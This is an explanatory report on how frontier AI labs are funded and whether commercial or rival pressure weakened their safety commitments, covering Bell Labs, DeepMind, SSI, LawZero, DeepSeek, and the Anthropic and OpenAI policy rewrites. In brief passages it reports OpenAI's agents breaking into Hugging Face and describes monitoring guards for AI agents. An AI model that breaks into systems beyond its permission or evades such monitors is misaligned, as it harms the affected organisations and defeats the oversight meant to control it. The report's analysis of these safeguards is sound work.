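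AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a small percentage of their revenue for research and other services. Regulators generally treated this as an operating cost that the companies could pass on to customers. If AT&T spent another $1 million on research, it could expect to collect roughly $1 million more from customers who had no other telephone company to switch to. A firm with competitors would have had to earn the money back from its discoveries.

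By the late 1960s Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, including some 1,200 with doctorates. Its scientists built the first transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information there a year later. They also made the first practical solar cell, wrote the Unix operating system and discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. AT&T had a business reason to look for the transistor, because it needed a replacement for fragile vacuum tubes, but it had no use for the radiation.

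AT&T's monopoly paid for research at Bell Labs, but the company could also suppress the results. In the 1930s a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers shelved it because they feared people would use the telephone less if a machine might record them. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents for free and to stay out of most other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Some of the public benefit that people credit to Bell Labs therefore came from the government forcing AT&T to share its patents.

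A second settlement took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept Bell Labs, but it lost the captive customers who had paid for the research. The laboratory's researchers continued to do good work for years. Steven Chu's team learned to cool atoms with lasers in 1985, and Yann LeCun developed neural networks that could read handwritten digits a few years later. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of the laboratory with its equipment business, Lucent, whose sales collapsed when the telecoms boom ended. Lucent's successor withdrew from basic physics in 2008, and Nokia took over what remained in 2016.

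Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American patenting in telecommunications rose after the break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old monopoly. The break-up was therefore not bad for research as a whole, but it reduced the kind that no competitor had reason to pay for, which includes much AI safety research.

### DeepMind inside Google

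Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with no product to sell, for a reported £400 million in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010. As a condition of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership, and by later accounts the board met once, at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015.

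The financial side of the deal worked much better. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind reported its first profit in 2020, £44 million on revenue of £826 million. But that revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet largely decided whether DeepMind made a profit.

This support paid for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. By 2022 DeepMind had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. A laboratory that depended on subscriptions would have found it hard to justify years of research on a free database. But when DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it held back the code for six months and limited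 what users could do with the online version. By then a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to design drugs.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get more independence from its owner, Alphabet. They thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, with Alphabet still funding the laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended that year without a deal. DeepMind had little to bargain with. Alphabet was its only important customer, and without Alphabet it would have needed several hundred million pounds a year from somewhere else. The founders could have threatened to resign, but Alphabet would have kept the code and the computers.

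OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 threatened Google's search business, which paid for the rest of the company. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group whose researchers had invented the transformer, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. Its main job was to build Gemini, which Google released that December and now puts into most of its products. After the merger, Google DeepMind introduced the publication embargo that the Financial Times reported.

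Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, perhaps curing cancer. He has also long favoured an international collaboration, like the physics laboratory CERN, for the last steps towards AGI. At Davos in January 2026 he indicated that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. He risks little by saying these things, since Alphabet makes the final decision. Still, they are useful evidence of the limits of a rich parent company, because Hassabis sped up even though he wanted to go slower and had no outside investors to satisfy.

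A parent company can be patient with a laboratory while its main business is safe, but frontier AI threatens the main business of nearly every company rich enough to pay for it. AT&T never had to fear that a rival would make its telephone network obsolete within a year. Google's search business looked almost as secure until 2022, and in August 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in it.

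### Investors who agreed to wait

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then changed his mind, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would release nothing before it, so it would have no customers to satisfy or quarterly sales to report. SSI promised that this business model would leave its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

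Investors gave SSI billions of dollars on these terms. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue, and published no research in its first two years. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion from backers including Alphabet and the venture funds Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia.

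That would have covered less than five months of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because other laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers. He has a point, but Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in that half-year, so excluding that spending still doesn't bring SSI close.

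In the same interview, Sutskever said that SSI might release something before superintelligence, because development could take a long time and there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. This is a reasonable argument about safety, since people can't prepare for a technology they have never seen, but a laboratory running short of money would make the same argument.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced an investment in SSI on 27 July 2026. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, and that its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Neither company disclosed the sum, but Globes put it at about $5 billion (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the $7 billion total includes this investment.

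Globes expected Nvidia to recover its investment in SSI through chip sales, which would make the deal another case of circular financing. If SSI spent $5 billion on chips that cost Nvidia a third of their price to make, Nvidia would in effect pay about $1.7 billion for a $5 billion stake. The cost would be higher if Nvidia could have sold those chips to someone else. Either way, Nvidia has less reason than other investors to mind waiting for a return and more reason to want SSI to have a bigger computer.

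The other investors may be less relaxed. Globes reported in August that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said publicly that SSI planned to release its first model that month. SSI said nothing, and it doesn't appear to have released a model.

The model is rumoured to be able to keep learning after its release by updating its own weights, the internal numbers set during training. Some experts told Globes that this should also make it safer, but that is hard to assess without published research. One concern is that developers test a model before release, and if its weights then change with use, the tests no longer cover the version people are using. Nvidia saw SSI's secret research before it invested, but independent safety researchers have not had that opportunity.

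Investors who can wait for revenue still expect a return, and the longer they wait, the larger it must be. Suppose SSI's investors want 20% a year and expect to wait five years. The company is valued at $32 billion, so its expected value after five years must be about $80 billion (32 × 1.2⁵). If they think it has a 5% chance of succeeding and will otherwise be worthless, success has to be worth $80 billion ÷ 0.05, or $1.6 trillion, which is more than OpenAI's latest valuation. Only a technology that transforms the economy could pay that much. A modest, cautious success would not provide the return these investors need, so the company is still under pressure to build something enormous, even if it doesn't have to ship a product this quarter.

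SSI's investors can also lose the staff they are betting on. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. SSI refused, and its chief executive, Gross, went to work for Meta. SSI had just over 50 employees in August 2026, so a few more departures like that could do more damage than a year without sales.

### What donors have paid for

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, so LawZero would need new donations by the end of 2026.

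LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most laboratories are developing agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. A Scientist AI would have no goals. It would come up with competing theories to explain the data it had seen, and then answer questions by averaging over all of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other researchers, suggests using it as a guard that checks each action an agent proposes:

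chance of harm = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × chance of harm if it is true)

Suppose one theory is 90% likely and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another is 10% likely and implies a 20% chance. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If the limit were 1%, the guard would block the action. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate 0.1% and allow it.

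Commercial laboratories have little reason to be the first to develop a guard for AI agents. Customers want agents that finish their work, and a guard adds cost and sometimes blocks an agent's actions. A donor who cares about strangers has better reasons to fund it, and $30 million is enough for a team of researchers and experiments on small models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is older and several times larger. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014, and his estate continued to support it after his death in 2018. Its budget has reportedly been around $100 million a year. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it another $152 million, mostly over five years, to build open models for scientists.

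Ai2 publishes nearly everything about its Olmo language models, including the training data, the code and versions saved partway through training. Outsiders can therefore trace a model's behaviour back to what it learned from, which they can't do with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ai2 says that training the largest Olmo 3 model in 2025 took about 1,000 Nvidia chips and 56 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $2.75 million. Record training runs cost hundreds of millions, and Olmo is correspondingly less capable. It is very good for studying how training works, but dangers that appear only in the most capable systems won't show up in it.

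OpenAI also relied on donations in its early years, until it decided that it needed billions of dollars. LawZero and Ai2 have avoided that decision by not trying to build the most capable models.

### DeepSeek and its founder's fortune

DeepSeek tried to avoid depending on its own revenue, and for three years it took no outside money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023, and High-Flyer, his computer-driven hedge fund, paid for its research and compute, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. The final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's own figures. People often mistake this figure for the cost of the whole model.

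At a meeting in May 2026, Liang told potential investors how he ran DeepSeek, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but firms that had invested in the company did (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang was trying to impress the potential investors, who knew they would have to wait for their money.

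By this account, DeepSeek used its independence in ways an ordinary company would struggle to copy. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reported that staff had no performance targets and could spend about half their time on whatever they liked. Liang thought it would have been a waste of time to discuss product lines at any point in the previous three years. He set prices so that new equipment would pay for itself in ten months, and believed he could double those prices without usage falling much. But the low prices also had a commercial advantage. DeepSeek gives its models away, so other firms can run them and compete with it, and Liang said his prices were too low for those firms to make a profit.

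The arrangement ended in 2026, and the immediate reason was the need to keep staff. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model, published in April, listed 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left, and core researchers had gone to Tencent and ByteDance. DeepSeek had given its staff share options, but without outside investors, nobody knew what the options were worth. Selling shares would establish a price. OpenAI had given a similar reason for taking investment in 2019.

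Compute was the other reason. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. He estimated that the training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips, which he put at a twentieth of its American rivals' compute.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June and another 100 billion yuan in October, about $22 billion in total. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round, more than any other investor. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors. State-controlled China Mobile and China Telecom took part in the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's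 DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

Liang gave away very little control in return. He still held more than 75% of the company after the first round. Most of the outside investors bought in through a partnership that he manages, and they can't sell for five years. Only a state AI fund with 0.28% got votes of its own. These terms are stricter than the ones Anthropic's public shareholders accepted, because those shareholders can sell whenever they like.

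But DeepSeek now faces pressure to earn a return anyway. 虎嗅网 reports that it is preparing to list in Shanghai, perhaps in 2027, although Liang had told investors that he didn't start the company to list it. Its sales were running at about $1 billion a year by September 2026.

More money won't immediately bring DeepSeek to the frontier either. It plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, but Huawei could initially supply only about 16,000. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, so even the full 160,000 would equal about 40,000 Nvidia chips, fewer than he said a single large training run needs.

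Freedom from investors also did not make DeepSeek especially cautious. When Liang talks about restraint, he means restraint in seeking profit. He wants to build AGI, expects models to start developing their own successors once they can learn continuously, and says he will give away even his strongest model. DeepSeek's source of funding would do little to reassure someone who worries about misuse or self-improving AI. A founder who pays for a laboratory can set its priorities, and Liang wanted to make AI more capable and cheaper.

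### How far does the money go?

The table shows rough monthly averages. DeepSeek's figure is based on its estimated costs for January to July 2026, which are its net loss (715 million yuan) plus its revenue (475 million yuan). SSI hasn't published its spending, so its figure is the money it raised divided by the 26 months to August 2026. Alphabet doesn't publish a budget for Google DeepMind.

| Laboratory | Main source of money | Average per month |
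|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Donors | $1.7 million |
| Ai2 | Paul Allen's estate | about $8 million |
| DeepSeek, early 2026 | Founder and hedge fund | about $25 million |
| SSI | Investors | about $270 million raised |
| Anthropic, compute only | Customers and investors | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI, compute only | Customers and investors | $4.2 billion |

Anthropic's compute alone costs about 60 times as much as DeepSeek's entire operation did in early 2026, and nearly 900 times as much as LawZero's. The gap with DeepSeek is probably smaller than it looks, because companies spread the cost of chips they own over several years, while Anthropic mostly rents its chips. Even if DeepSeek's real spending were three times as high, Anthropic would still spend about 20 times as much.

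A small budget goes further in safety research than in building models. LawZero can experiment on models that DeepSeek and others give away, without paying to train them. Liang thought in May that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American laboratories, so its models are good enough for studying most problems that today's models have. They are less useful for studying a danger that first appears in next year's models, because a warning 12 months late might come after companies had put those models into wide use.

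LawZero will eventually face the same difficulty with its own invention. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent could do harm that the guard doesn't predict. A guard for a frontier agent might therefore need a frontier-sized training run, which would cost many times LawZero's starting budget. Bengio planned to show that the method works on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the full-sized version.

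## Have laboratories weakened safety commitments under commercial pressure?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened written promises about what they would do if a model became dangerous. Both cited the behaviour of rivals as a reason, and there is less evidence that investors asked for the changes. Both have also sometimes slowed down when no rival did.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and security against criminal hackers, while ASL-4 was meant to stop theft by governments.

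In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became capable enough to need ASL-3 security before that security was ready, Anthropic would "pause training". The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no such general rule.

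| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | The required safeguards aren't ready | It has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| If a rival is careless | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay |
| Security against theft by governments | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
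| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
| Who approves changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the trustees | The same |

The new duties to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has no lead, it must delay to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If it has four competitors and is independently 80% sure that each is careful, it can be only 41% sure that all four are (0.8⁴). Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race with one reckless competitor, which is where race dynamics are most dangerous.

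The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but the 2026 version starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if rivals do or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

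Anthropic had made smaller changes before. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and so they added little to the risk. It put ASL-3 into use later that month. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold for replacing such a researcher, along with the duty to explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model that reached it pursuing harmful goals.

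Both times, Anthropic relaxed a requirement shortly before it was likely to apply. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if an honest company examined a rule closely only when it was about to apply.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Biological weapons illustrate the first problem. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies hadn't shown that it was high, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished.

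In other statements, Anthropic put more weight on rivals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because of flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the necessary security in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years.

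Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Still, his account is the best direct evidence of commercial pressure on safety decisions at Anthropic, because he is an insider and was defending the company's new policy.

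A rule that makes a company stop when it finds danger gives it a reason not to find any. Anthropic solved this by removing the requirement to stop. It could instead have kept the requirement and let someone with no financial stake judge the danger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes a small way towards that. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because its models add little to the risk that rivals already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its risk report. Under a later version of the policy, the trustees have also been able since April 2026 to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers.

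Anthropic's trust didn't prevent the company from rewriting its safety policy. The policy required Anthropic only to consult the trustees, and the board, which included directors the trustees had elected, approved the changes unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a promise it wouldn't have kept. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and prefer openness about the limits to a promise nobody would keep. But they point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a company's report of high risk would get much less attention if the company carried on. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

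### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had promised to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a High model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

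The same version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases or develops a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

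These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, which could apply before a rival had passed the threshold and didn't require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival. But the first condition gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI could call that addition small, and so could each of the next five companies. The third condition limits how far they can undercut one another, but that limit still depends on how careful the least careful developer is.

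OpenAI also stopped treating mass persuasion as one of the framework's main risks, arguing that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune reported that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better organised than the old one, but too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

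OpenAI had expected to update its safety framework again before any model reached the framework's Critical risk level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI tightened its safeguards rather than use the framework's clause about rivals.

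### Less time and less compute for safety

A company can keep a written commitment and still devote less time to carrying it out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests. That reasonably explains part of the change, since a company that releases models every few months can't spend half a year testing each one. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came out shortly after these reports.

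The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that the company hadn't cut corners.

The clearest broken promise is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Both leaders left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

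OpenAI's promise would have become easier to keep over time. If the company's compute tripled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years. It was harder to keep in 2023, when chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them to serve ChatGPT's users.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

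### Dismissals and resignations

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that they accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

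Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Even if OpenAI followed its rules, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to outside testers. The three researchers said they feared that staff had already become less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was trying to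 show a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

Coxon gave up a job at a company whose shares were about to make many of its staff rich, so he clearly meant what he said. But resignations are a poor measure of how a company is changing. Satisfied researchers who stay rarely make the news, and some people join Anthropic from other laboratories, as Leike did after leaving OpenAI. Coxon's resignation is also weak evidence of change because he objected to building advanced AI at all in present conditions, which Anthropic has done under every version of its policy.

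### When laboratories slowed down

Some decisions cost the companies money, such as Anthropic's choice to hold back a model that could carry out cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did this even though safeguards can annoy paying customers by blocking harmless requests.

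OpenAI slowed model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It also introduced monitoring that uses roughly $1 of additional compute for every $5 of compute monitored. Staff are expected to stop the activity behind a top-priority alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and the need for stronger safeguards.

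On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying training by at least six weeks. He said the purpose was to improve security and alignment. The delay followed no particular incident. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

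The policy didn't require this delay, since Anthropic had said earlier that month that none of its models had reached the relevant threshold. However, the delay may have very little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue in the meantime. The delay is better evidence that Anthropic can slow down than that slowing down alone helps much. Kaplan had argued for dropping the old promise on the grounds that slowing down alone wouldn't help much.

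### Do safety ratings follow funding?

Laboratories with similar funding have received different safety grades, which suggests that the source of a laboratory's money does not by itself determine its conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asks independent experts to grade companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for preparing for threats to humanity's survival.

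Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory both have rich parent companies, but their grades were far apart. DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time, did worse than two companies that were raising billions from such investors. Legal structure fits the grades a little better than funding does, since the top two companies both have a public mission written into their governance. But people who worried about AI risk founded both companies, which could explain both the structure and the grades. However, Elon Musk has also worried about AI for years, and his company xAI got a D.

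Eight companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the index gives credit for publishing policies and test results, which isn't the same as being careful. It also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before OpenAI's agents escaped.

### Which pressure was it?

Pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from rivals, because investors lose money when a rival gets ahead. Google DeepMind provides the best comparison, since it has no outside investors of its own. In February 2025 it said in its safety framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic had broadened its exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Laboratories with quite different funding used the same excuse, which suggests that rivals mattered more than investors. However, the laboratories may have copied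 one another, and Alphabet's shareholders also want Google to win.

Politics can't explain why OpenAI withheld compute from its Superalignment team in 2023 and 2024, because the Biden administration was asking companies for more safety work at the time. Politics is a more plausible explanation at Anthropic, which cited hostility to regulation as a reason for changing its safety policy. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it released the new policy, but that dispute can't have prompted the change, because Karnofsky had been seeking it for a year.

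Anthropic still considered AI no less dangerous than before, and was warning that self-improving AI might be close. But it had changed its mind about whether it would help to stop alone. Its new view may be correct, but it is also very convenient for a company with a product to sell. New evidence of danger made OpenAI more cautious in August 2026, although it still had close rivals and needed investors. Fear of lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack could also explain that caution.

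Direct pressure from investors has the least evidence behind it. No investor in these cases is known to have demanded a weaker safety rule. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its listing, so plenty of new money may have made caution easier. The founders' control or the low cost of a six-week delay could equally explain the decision.

A much better test would be whether companies support a law that binds every developer. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change the incentives so that safety keeps pace. If rivals are the obstacle, these companies should support a law that requires all of them to stop at a dangerous threshold. If they oppose it, the need to earn a return becomes a more likely explanation.

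## Could a state pay for frontier AI, and would the result be safer?

A government could pay for a frontier AI laboratory itself, or put all of its country's frontier research into a single project under its control. No government is known to run a laboratory on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. Most public money for AI goes to data centres, scientific research and smaller models.

### What governments pay for now

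On 30 July 2026 the European Union invited companies to bid to build seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened and that the chips will be American.

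At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, €30 billion would buy about 0.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A single gigafactory would still hold twice as many chips as DeepSeek's founder thought a very large training run needs. Europe could therefore train a very large model by giving one laboratory a whole gigafactory for months, but it wants them to serve many companies and researchers.

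The United States has two main programmes. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, links the supercomputers and data of the Department of Energy's laboratories and uses AI to speed up science. The National AI Research Resource gives academics computing time that their universities can't afford. In 2023, an official task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot began in 2024 and relied partly on gifts from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia.

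In China, a national fund of 60 billion yuan invests in AI companies, Shanghai has offered them vouchers towards their computing bills, and some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

Switzerland has paid for a language model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites that had opted out of AI training. The larger version took roughly 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. It used about a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out two and a half years earlier. Like Ai2's Olmo, Apertus is useful for studying how training works, but it is far behind the frontier.

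The table compares these sums with Amazon's planned capital spending of $220 billion for 2026.

| Public programme | Approximate sum | Time Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, including hoped-for private money | $34 billion | 8 weeks |
| EU gigafactories, public money only | $11.4 billion | 19 days |
| China's national AI fund | $9 billion | 2 weeks |
| National AI Research Resource, full six-year proposal | $2.6 billion | 4 days |
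| Genesis Mission, first investments (December 2025) | $320 million | 13 hours |
| Apertus, chip time for the larger model | $12 million | half an hour |

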